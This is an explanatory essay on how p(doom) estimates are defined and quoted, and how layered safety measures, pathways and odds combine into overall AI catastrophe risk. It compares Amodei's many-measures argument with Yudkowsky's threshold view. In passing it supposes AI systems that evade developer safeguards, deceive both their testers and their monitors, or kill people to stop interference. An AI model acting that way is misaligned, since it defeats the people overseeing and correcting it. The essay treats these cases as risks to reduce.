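# Reducing the probability of AI catastrophe through many actions: how p(doom) is factored and how policy uses it

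## What p(doom) measures and how risk reductions combine

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, usually by some date. The term spread from people who worry about AI risk to the wider technology industry. Shendruk (2026) recalls in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that by 2023 the *New York Times* was calling it a "morbid new statistic". Shendruk reasonably objects to the word "statistic". We have no record of past civilisations that built advanced AI, so we can't count how often it ended badly. A p(doom) is a degree of belief, and some critics think that makes it unfit to guide policy.

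Some people treat p(doom) as a prediction, roughly like an earthquake forecast, while others treat it as a quantity that human action can change. In the second view, better training, monitoring, slower development, regulation and stronger public defences each remove part of the risk, and the fractions left after each one multiply together. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but it only works if we know which probability someone has quoted.

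### Why quoted figures differ

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted on X that AI could kill all humans and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, discusses this post alongside the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Tetlock found that expert predictions are often too vague to check, and the remedy was to require an objectively defined event and a deadline. Hubinger's forecast has both, since it gives the probability that everyone dies within ten years.

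The deadline is easy to lose when people repeat an estimate. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the ten-year period, but Shendruk restated the figure as a chance of destruction by 2030, a window of little more than four years. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, which it probably isn't, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only a little over 4% by the end of 2030.

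Most publicly stated p(doom) estimates have no deadline, and many don't clearly define the event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Researchers use more careful terms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity dies out or permanently loses the chance of reaching its potential. By this definition, a future in which AI systems hold all the power and people live comfortably under them could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

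An invented conversation in the comments on Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* shows how different definitions of "doom" cause confusion. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning the probability that AI takes control from humanity. Bob thinks that outcome is 95% likely, but he answers 5% because he takes "doom" to mean that AI kills everyone. Their answers differ by 85 points even though they nearly agree on how likely AI is to take control.

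Real figures have this problem too. Axios describes the estimate of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a different claim. When Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, backed Hubinger's warning, he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. His statement supports taking the danger seriously, but it isn't a second estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

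Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on which event is being forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts, in May and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause some event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The same panel's median was 2% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

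A headline that experts see "a more than 10% chance of AI catastrophe" is hard to interpret without the survey's definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)* reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts, in which 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. An outcome qualified if it caused a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows that the definition also included intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP's threshold in deaths is about 800 times higher, and its median expert gave a 0.3% probability of catastrophe by 2030.

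The table shows some of the current spread in estimates. AIRO is a set of automated forecasts from the same institute, each the median of answers from four leading AI models.

| Forecaster | Event as reported | Deadline | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | All humans die | Within a decade | Over 10% | Harford |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | "Doom" | None quoted | 10–20% | Axios |
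| Elon Musk | "Doom" | None quoted | About 20% | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, author on AI risk | Extinction | None quoted | Over 95% | Shendruk |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | "Doom" | None quoted | 99.99% | Axios |
| LEAP experts (median) | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AIRO | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |

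Definitions can't explain all of this. A person's probability of extinction can't be higher than their probability that a tenth of humanity is killed, because extinction is the narrower event. Yet Hubinger's ten-year figure for extinction is higher than the median LEAP expert's figure for the wider event by 2050, so they disagree about AI itself. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sides with Hubinger, giving at least a 10% chance of extinction, which The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Nanda as calling "ridiculously high". On the other side, Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, told Axios's readers only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

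### Are human responses already in the number?

Forecasts also differ in whether they are conditional, which is probably the most important ambiguity for policy. An unconditional forecast covers everything that might happen, including what people may do about the danger, while a conditional forecast starts from an assumption. King's essay points out that some people quote the chance of doom outright, while others quote the chance of doom if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across the board) or superintelligence. The conditional figures can be far higher because they leave out the worlds in which nobody builds such a system.

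The same goes for laws and safety work. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 40% if governments do nothing and 4% if they regulate well. One thinks good regulation is as likely as not, and so arrives at an overall p(doom) of

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 4% = 22%.

The other thinks good regulation is 90% likely and gets 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6%. They agree about AI and disagree only about what governments will do. The second person would be wrong to conclude from 7.6% that regulation isn't worth the trouble, since the figure is low because it assumes regulation is likely. Hubinger's sentence, like nearly all the others in the table, doesn't specify how much of a response it assumes.

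The *baseline risk* is the probability of catastrophe if people do not take a given set of measures. The *conditional risk* is the probability of catastrophe if a stated measure or policy is in place. In the example, the baseline risk is 40% and the conditional risk under good regulation is 4%. Neither 22% nor 7.6% is a baseline risk. Someone who subtracts the benefit of expected measures from an unconditional figure that already includes it counts that benefit twice.

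Forecasters have begun to ask the conditional questions directly. Experts in the LEAP survey estimated the risk of catastrophe under two assumptions about how fast AI advances. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median estimate is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The speed of progress isn't itself a policy, though policy may affect it. The survey of 272 experts came closer to a policy comparison by collecting estimates both under business as usual and with "pragmatic mitigations" in place.

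A forecast of risk conditional on a policy being adopted can mislead about whether the policy reduces risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts ordinary questions, such as whether the Democrats will win the next election, with conditional ones, such as how a win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. A similar conditional question could be asked about a severe AI treaty. Governments might sign such a treaty mainly in worlds where AI has already done something frightening, and those worlds could be more dangerous than average even if the treaty helps. A forecaster who only imagines learning that the treaty exists might therefore raise their estimate of p(doom). Deciding whether to sign requires comparing the same world with and without the treaty.

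### Relative and absolute reductions

"This would cut the risk by 10%" can describe a relative or an absolute reduction. If the risk starts at 10%, a relative reduction removes a tenth of it, leaving 9%, while an absolute reduction removes 10 percentage points, leaving zero.

The value of a risk reduction depends on whether it is absolute or relative. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) supposes that mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, and values this at more than eight million lives in expectation. This is correct if 0.1% is an absolute reduction, a tenth of a percentage point, multiplied by a little over eight billion people. If it were a relative reduction from a baseline of 10%, the probability would fall to 9.99% and the expected saving would be about 800,000 lives, a tenth as many.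 The ratio between the two estimates depends entirely on the baseline.

The effect of a single measure is usually easier to estimate in relative terms. An engineer might have some idea what share of dangerous behaviour a monitoring system catches without having any idea how likely catastrophe is overall. Converting that share into percentage points requires a baseline probability of catastrophe, and estimates of that range from under 1% to over 99%.

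### The chain rule and the product over measures

Suppose that catastrophe requires three things. A developer builds a system whose goals conflict with what people intended (call this A), the system gets past the developer's safeguards (B), and nobody manages to contain it afterwards (C). The chain rule of probability gives the chance of all three:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

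With 50%, 40% and 50%, the result is 10%. Halve any one of the factors and the result halves.

The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any events. It does not require independence, the condition that one event makes no difference to the probability of another. People often miss this because the version they learn at school, P(A) × P(B), does require independence. In the chain rule, each factor already takes the earlier events into account. If safeguards fail against 10% of systems in general but 40% of badly aligned ones, the correct factor is 40%. Using 10% would wrongly lower the total to 2.5%, because that figure ignores the effect of bad alignment on the safeguards. How often safeguards fail together is an empirical question.

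Measures that reduce risk combine in the same way. Call the share of the risk that is left after a measure its *remaining fraction*, so that a measure which cuts risk by 20% has a remaining fraction of 0.8. Then

risk after *n* measures = baseline risk × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ,

where each f is the remaining fraction of one measure. Take a baseline of 20% and five measures, each of which removes 20% of whatever risk it finds. The risk falls to 16%, then 12.8%, 10.2%, 8.2%, and finally

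20% × 0.8⁵ ≈ 6.6%.

Each measure works only on the risk the others have left, so the first takes off 4 percentage points and the fifth about 1.6. The five cuts therefore can't be added together to remove 100% of the risk. Further measures of the same size would never bring the risk to zero, and getting it from 20% to below 1% takes fourteen in total. Still, five modest measures together reduce the risk to 6.6%, about a third of its original level.

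Because the baseline is a separate factor in the product, people who disagree about p(doom) can still agree on which measures work best. The same five measures would take someone who starts at 95% down to about 31%, and someone who starts at 2% down to about 0.7%, a reduction of about two thirds in both cases. They may still disagree strongly about how much money or delay the reduction is worth, since the risk falls by 64 percentage points for the first person and a little over one for the second.

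The formula assumes that each remaining fraction stays the same whatever else people do. One can make it true by definition, by letting f₂ stand for the risk with both measures divided by the risk with only the first, and so on down the list. But then f₂ describes the effect of the second measure *in the presence of* the first, which can't be determined from a study of the second measure alone. Suppose that monitoring and better training would each remove 20% of the risk on their own, and that they would prevent exactly the same disasters. With both in place, the remaining fraction is 0.8, not the 0.64 obtained by multiplying their separate fractions. Slower development, on the other hand, might do little by itself but give engineers the time to make monitoring work, and then the pair would reduce the risk by more than the product of their separate fractions suggests.

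### The product over pathways

There may also be several distinct routes to catastrophe, or *pathways*: an AI system escapes human control, say, or a terrorist uses AI to engineer a pandemic. Humanity has to survive all of them. If the pathways are independent, it is the survival probabilities that multiply:

probability of survival = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ),

where each r is the risk from one pathway. With two pathways at 10% each, survival is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the total risk is 19%. (It falls short of 20% because there is a 1% chance that both happen, and a simple sum would count that twice.)

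If a measure halves one of the two risks, from 10% to 5%, the probability of survival becomes 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%, and the total risk falls from 19% to 14.5%. The measure's remaining fraction for the total is 14.5/19, or about 0.76, because it doesn't affect the other pathway. Someone who heard that the measure "halves the risk" and applied that to the total would expect 9.5%. Getting near that figure requires halving both risks, which gives 9.75%.

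This is also a common reason the constant-fraction assumption fails. Suppose a second measure halves the same pathway again, from 5% to 2.5%. The total falls from 14.5% to 12.25%, so the remaining fraction is about 0.84 this time, even though the measure halved its pathway just as the first one did. Further measures on this pathway can never bring the total below 10%, because the untouched pathway still contributes 10%. Ten safeguards against loss of control, each credited with a large percentage reduction, may therefore lower p(doom) much less than multiplying their remaining fractions would suggest. It is safer to multiply remaining fractions within each pathway before combining the pathways.

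### Which risk to work on

Because the chances of surviving each pathway multiply, reducing one risk helps little if another catastrophe is nearly certain. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example in which humanity faces two independent catastrophes, with a 4% chance of surviving one and a 40% chance of surviving the other. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project is better even though its improvement is smaller, because it raises the chance of surviving both catastrophes to 3.6% (9% × 40%), while the second raises it to only 3.2% (4% × 80%).

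For each risk, the general rule uses the present chance of surviving it, *s*, and its addressability, *a*, which is how much each dollar adds to that chance. A dollar spent on one risk raises overall survival by *a* times the product of the chances of surviving all the other risks, or equivalently by overall survival times *a*/*s*. So the next dollar should go to the risk with the highest *a*/*s*. As money is spent on that risk, *s* rises and *a*/*s* falls until it equals the next highest ratio, and from then on the money should be split between the two risks.

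Suppose three risks have survival chances of 30%, 40% and 60%, and spending a full $100 million budget on any one of them would raise its survival chance to 90%. Under the rule, $65 million goes to the worst risk, $35 million to the middle one and nothing to the third. This raises the chance of surviving all three from 7% to about 24%, while an even split raises it to only 20%.

Elga and colleagues gave online participants problems of this type, with an imaginary $100 million to divide among three risks. Participants favoured the risks that money could reduce most, but they still spread the money too evenly and gave too little weight to low chances of survival. In a version that displayed the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each survival chance, those who passed the comprehension check did no better. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers whole portfolios instead,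 each with its estimated effect on total risk. The participants were members of the public, not officials, and the problems assumed that every dollar does as much good as the last, which is rarely true of real spending. But the suggestion relies on neither the choice of participants nor that assumption, because a measure's effect on total risk depends on what else is in the portfolio.

How much this matters depends on how large the risks are. When Elga presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Vasco objected that real extinction risks are small, and that for small risks the combined reduction is very nearly the sum of the separate reductions. Elga replied by comparing the effect of the same small increase in survival chance when applied to either of two risks. If the survival chances are 90% and 99%, the increase is worth 10% more when applied to the larger risk.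 If they are 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when survival chances are above 90%.

So someone who puts every pathway below 10% can mostly ignore the ratio and look for the largest absolute reduction per dollar. That will often still mean working on the big pathways, because halving a 10% risk removes ten times as many percentage points as halving a 1% risk. The ratio matters much more to someone who shares Yudkowsky's 95% estimate. If the chance of surviving AI is 5% and the chance of surviving some unrelated danger is 99%, raising the first by one percentage point is worth nearly twenty times as much as raising the second by one point.

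## The case that many partial measures can make the risk small

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that human choices largely decide how dangerous AI is. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he recalls that when he entered the field, some people imagined building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought this was wrong because people can change the risk, so they should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. He writes that no one can reduce the risks to exactly zero, but with the right choices "we can make them very small".

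Amodei's claim that the risk can be "very small" is conditional on good choices. His own estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome, 10–25%, isn't small, but the two are consistent if the estimate averages over good and bad choices. He doesn't put a number on "very small", and one can't be derived from the argument about dice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is more than 95% likely, also believes that action changes the odds, which is why he wants governments to halt development. Amodei's case also depends on measures short of a halt being strong enough.

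### The measures and who takes them

Most of the measures Amodei names fall to developers. Whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developer installs and how it tests them. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an earlier essay from September 2026, adds steps that also need outside evaluators and governments. The table combines both sets of measures.

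| Measure | Problem it addresses | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse, with tests | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Developers |
| Careful training, and methods for seeing what a model is doing internally | Loss of control | Developers |
| Holding back a model when something looks wrong | Loss of control | Developers, by choice or under law |
| AI systems used for defence | AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously | Not specified |
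| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Safety commitments that nobody can verify | Companies and third parties such as the non-profit METR |
| Common safety standards and limits on pace | Progress that outruns safety work | Companies in democracies, with government support |
| International coordination | Competition between countries | Democratic governments, dealing with authoritarian ones |

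Slower progress would reduce the risk mainly by improving the other measures. When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research "could greatly reduce the risk". In the product formula, this kind of delay lowers the fractions of risk that remain after training and monitoring, so giving it a separate factor would count the benefit twice.

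Anthropic has started with its own models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

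Amodei expects good practice to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that its rivals can adopt. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei also asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is an insider's account without figures. He also concedes that a safety-minded company at the front of the field speeds the field up, so the strategy lowers total risk only if better practices reduce risk by more than the faster pace adds.

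Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks it's possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development wasn't possible. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he also called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, presumably because people who think the odds are fixed have no reason to try to change them. At that point he wanted only limited government rules until there was stronger evidence of danger, but by November he was outlining federal legislation.

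### Barriers with holes in them

Safety engineers reasoned this way long before anyone applied the idea to AI. The best-known example is the "Swiss cheese model" of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied accidents. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, criticised tracing an accident to one person's mistake, because this separates the mistake from the system around it. In the model, a series of barriers stands between a hazard and the people it could harm. Each barrier has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and these open, close and move about. An accident happens when holes in every barrier line up. Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, describes how the model developed over about ten years, during which John Wreathall directly influenced it.

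The model supports Amodei's side because no barrier has to be perfect. Finding a hole in every known AI safety method doesn't show that the methods fail together. If training leaves an AI with a bad goal, a monitor may still catch what it does, and if the monitor misses it, someone may be able to shut the system down.

But the model treats accidents as largely a matter of chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that it draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". That assumption fits hospitals better than terrorists or hostile AI systems, which might search for a path through the holes. Even in hospitals, the holes line up more often than they would by chance. *Swiss cheese model*, from the US health-care quality agency AHRQ, gives the example of a technician who mislabels an X-ray and a surgeon who doesn't notice, both because they are in a hurry.

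### How chemical engineers count layers

Reason's picture has no numbers, so it can't show when there are enough slices. Chemical companies had to decide this for real plants. According to *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, managers and engineers sometimes settled it by subjective arguments, emotional appeals or "the loudness or persistence of an individual". Layer of protection analysis replaced this with a calculation. Kazarians and Busby (2018), in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry*, report that California now requires all its petroleum refineries to use it or a similar method.

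The analyst takes one accident scenario at a time and calculates

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ,

where each P is the probability that one layer fails when the plant needs it. The full version also includes factors such as the chance that a leak ignites or that anyone is nearby.

Suppose a control system fails once in ten years, and that this could cause an explosion. An operator should respond to the alarm, an automatic interlock should shut the process down, and a relief valve should release the pressure. With the typical values that Kazarians and Busby list, the operator fails one time in 10, the interlock one time in 10 and the valve one time in 100. The frequency of an explosion is then

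0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year,

or once in 100,000 years. This just meets their example target for accidents that kill several people. Without the valve the figure would be once in 1,000 years, and the company would have to add protection that fails no more than one time in 100.

Analysts can't put every useful safeguard into the product. The method began with three conditions for counting a layer, and the list has since grown to seven:

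- Independence: the layer doesn't rely on anything that caused the problem or on any other layer in the calculation.
- Functionality: it can detect the problem and prevent the harm, and it acts quickly enough.
- Integrity: its design and maintenance reduce the risk by a known amount.
- Reliability: it is in service whenever the plant needs it, and it doesn't go off by mistake.
- Auditability: staff can test it periodically.
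- Access security: physical or administrative controls stop unauthorised changes.
- Management of change: the plant reviews and documents every alteration.

Independence usually takes the most work to show. Two devices that share a sensor or a computer may count as only one layer. The typical values are also conservative about duplicates. A single relief valve fails one time in 100, so two independent valves should both fail one time in 10,000, but the listed figure for a pair is one in 1,000. That figure assumes the second valve cuts the risk by a factor of only ten.

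Few AI safety measures would pass all seven tests today. Anthropic's 14-day wait wouldn't, because nobody knows how much risk it removes and the company can change its length. It could still be useful. Kazarians and Busby point out that corrosion inspections usually fail the tests too, even where they protect a plant adequately. But the chemical industry's numbers for its layers of protection can't be applied to AI, because an engineer can look up how often relief valves stick, while no comparable record exists for safeguards against a system more capable than any that people have built.

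### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the idea to whole societies. They divide humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience allows enough people to survive and recover. A danger causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so

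probability of extinction = c × g × e.

Here c is the probability that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins, g is the probability that it then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. This is the chain rule again, since g and e are conditional on the earlier layers having failed.

Suppose c is 40%, g is 50% and e is 20% for some danger, so the probability of extinction is 4%. Taking ten percentage points off c lowers it to 3%, off g to 3.2%, and off e to 2%. The reduction is largest in the last layer because ten points is half of e. Halving c or g would also bring the total to 2%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which probability they can halve most often with the money they have, and to ignore the size of the change in percentage points.

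They argue against neglecting any layer because returns diminish. Suppose the first halving of the risk at any layer costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion. A government that spends $3 billion on prevention alone gets two halvings, and the 4% risk falls to 1%. If it instead spends $1 billion on each of the three layers, it gets three halvings, and the risk falls to 0.5%.

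The advice has two exceptions. First, a small budget may run out before the first layer becomes expensive to improve, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading the money only when there is a lot of it. Second, spending can barely improve some layers. The damage from a large asteroid impact would almost certainly be global, and a response could do little about that, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead.

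AI could also make one layer hopeless. One of their examples is an AI system that unexpectedly improves itself and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Unlike a flood or a famine, such a system could anticipate the shelters and search for the people inside. In that case e might be close to 100% and very hard to halve, so nearly all the reduction in risk would have to come from prevention and response. Vaccines and isolated refuges might still work against an engineered pandemic, even if a terrorist had used AI to design the virus. The three-layer argument is therefore stronger for misuse of AI than for a hostile system that outthinks everyone.

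It also covers only extinction, while many definitions of doom include people surviving but permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) broadens resilience to match, requiring that people stay alive, keep or rebuild a working civilisation, and retain meaningful control over their future.

Some improvements to resilience may be cheap. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), work on AI safety has concentrated "almost entirely on prevention and alignment" and overlooked resilience. One of its proposals is to prepare for the harm that containment itself would cause. If stopping a runaway AI system meant shutting down critical infrastructure, a country would need ways to supply food and water in the meantime. A government with such plans could order a shutdown sooner, so work on resilience would also improve the response.

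The simple product misses effects like this unless someone re-estimates the factors together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out interactions between layers, including harmful ones such as travel restrictions slowing research on a treatment during a pandemic. They also warn about conditions that weaken several layers at once, such as a regional war that makes international cooperation harder.

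### Adoption by AI researchers and developers

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika use another product in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) to show where different kinds of research help. Disaster planners write

risk ≈ hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

For a flood, the hazard is the water, the exposure is the people and buildings in its way, and the vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. In AI, alignment research reduces the hazard by making models less inclined to do damage. Monitoring reduces exposure, because operators who spot a dangerous model can avoid relying on it. Robustness research reduces vulnerability by making systems harder to break or trick. The formula sorts research projects by the factor they affect, which helps someone choose what to work on, but there are no measured values to multiply.

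*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) similarly proposed bringing defence in depth over from nuclear safety and computer security. The leading companies now use the same language. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) makes defence in depth a principle and describes stacking safety measures so that all of them would have to fail before an incident occurred. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out two lines of defence against misaligned AI. Developers first try to train a model that shares their aims, and then use monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if training fails.

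The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, also covers layered safeguards, including measures to make society more resilient. It groups these measures by whether they help people resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Examples include stocks of vaccines and medical equipment, and designs that keep a human involved so that essential services continue when an AI system fails.

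None of these three documents multiplies the layers' failure probabilities into an overall chance of catastrophe. That is reasonable when nobody has good estimates of those probabilities, since invented figures would be worse than none. But it leaves the developers roughly where chemical companies were before layer of protection analysis, with several safeguards and no agreed way to tell whether they are enough.

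### What the argument depends on

Making the risk "very small" requires either a few strong measures or many weaker ones. From a baseline risk of 20%, 24 measures that each remove a fifth of the remaining risk would bring it below 0.1%. Three measures as strong as a typical plant interlock, each stopping nine cases in ten, would bring it from the same baseline to 0.02%. Amodei's essays make a plausible case that training, monitoring and extra time all help, but they don't show which calculation is closer to the truth. The measures also have to keep working as AI systems become more capable.

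The measures also mustn't fail together too often. If a model can deceive both the researchers who test it during training and the monitor that checks it afterwards, the two safeguards may be little better than one. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai have examined how far current alignment techniques share such weaknesses.

Finally, the measures have to be carried out, even by reluctant companies. Amodei has recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Straits Times contrasts this with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. Competition makes even short delays a disadvantage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

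One reluctant company can undo most of the benefit. If five developers' systems pose independent risks, and four developers cut their risk to 0.1% while the fifth stays at 10%, the total is about 10.4%. It would still be 10% if those four reached zero. Amodei accepts this point. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that a single company breaking ranks could endanger everyone, however careful the others are. He therefore wants rules that bind every frontier developer.

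## The case that partial measures fall short or backfire

Multiplying remaining fractions assumes that a measure removes the same share of the risk however large the risk is. Some critics think survival has a threshold, and that a set of measures that falls short of it achieves almost nothing. Others think safety work can raise the total risk by allowing people to build more dangerous systems before anything goes wrong.

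### The logistic success curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the threshold argument in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded. In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a company that builds drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. She worries that thieves will trick the drones into handing over money, but the company's head, Mr Topaz, sees no problem. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to give him a few tips, and hopes this might raise the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10%.

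Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. She puts the project's odds at a million to one against. Tactful advice might improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to one against, but that would raise the chance of success only from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, which Coral rounds to "0.0% to 0.0%". If the project had started with a 15% chance of success, the same fivefold improvement in the odds would have raised it to about 47%.

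The chance of success then follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effort increases, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top. The same small percentage increase in the odds adds about 25 times as many percentage points to the chance of success when that chance is 50% as when it is 1%.

Security gives one reason to expect a curve like this. An attacker needs only one weak point, so Coral insists that the builders make every exposed part robust, along with everything those parts interact with. Suppose a system is secure only if all ten of its parts are sound, and each part independently has a 60% chance of being sound. The system then has a 0.6% chance of being secure. Perfecting one part raises that chance to only 1%, but once nine parts are perfect, perfecting the tenth raises it from 60% to 100%. In the Swiss cheese model, by contrast, any single barrier that holds prevents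 the accident. Much of the dispute is about whether AI safeguards are more like those barriers or more like the parts of Coral's system.

The curve also follows from uncertainty about how much safety work is enough. Suppose humanity survives if the total work *w* exceeds some threshold, and our best guess for the threshold is *m*, with a bell-shaped spread of size *s* around it. If the bell has the logistic shape, then

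odds of survival = e^((w − m)/s),

so every extra unit of work multiplies the odds by the same amount. When *m* is far beyond anything people have done, the next measure is very unlikely to be the one that gets us over the threshold. A constant remaining fraction of 0.8 expresses a different belief. It means that whenever the work so far isn't enough, the next measure has a 20% chance of making it enough, however much remains to be done.

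### Multiplying risks or multiplying odds

A measure that cuts a 20% risk to 16% can be modeled as multiplying the risk by 0.8 or as multiplying the odds of doom by about 0.76, from 0.25 to 0.19. Both models fit the same observation, but they can give very different results from another baseline. The table applies five such measures.

| Baseline risk | After five measures, if risks multiply | After five measures, if odds multiply |
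|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 16% | 20% |
| 95% | 31% | 83% |
| 99% | 32% | 96% |

In the last row, the odds of doom start at 99 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.76 five times brings them to about 25 to 1, a probability of 96%.

The choice of formula matters little for someone who starts at a 20% risk of catastrophe, but at 99% it determines whether five modest measures remove most of the risk or hardly any. If each measure cuts the risk by a fixed proportion, the five give the same proportional benefit at any baseline. If each cuts the odds by a fixed proportion instead, they remove 70% of the risk for someone at 20% and about 3% for someone at 99%. Two people could agree on the 99% baseline, and on how well each measure works against a 20% risk, and still be 64 percentage points apart on what the five would achieve. So a good deal of the disagreement between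 Yudkowsky and people like Amodei could come from the formula, even if they had the same opinion of every safeguard.

Enough measures can still make catastrophe unlikely if each one multiplies the odds rather than the risk. It takes 17 of these measures to bring a 99% risk below 50%. Bringing it below 1% takes 34, compared with 21 if risks multiply. The first eight reduce the risk by only about 7 percentage points and the next nine by more than 40, so someone who gave up after eight because nothing seemed to be improving would miss the larger reductions.

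In 2022 Yudkowsky, by then much more pessimistic, proposed measuring progress in log-odds of survival, under the slogan "death with dignity". Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a project that doubles the odds of survival adds one bit, whatever the odds were before. The measure in the table adds about 0.4 bits, and getting from 99% doom to an even chance takes 6.6 bits. The proposal was partly about morale, since people can see bits add up while the percentage barely moves. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log-odds, but objects that "dying with dignity" is a demotivating way to think about that goal.

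Log-odds are less useful for comparing AI with other causes. One bit raises a 1% chance of survival to 2%, but it raises a 50% chance to 67%, and the second increase saves far more lives in expectation.

Yudkowsky made up the million-to-one odds, so the dialogue can explain what follows if humanity is near the bottom of the curve, but it can't show that we are there. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", concedes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if this stops being true as AI becomes more capable.

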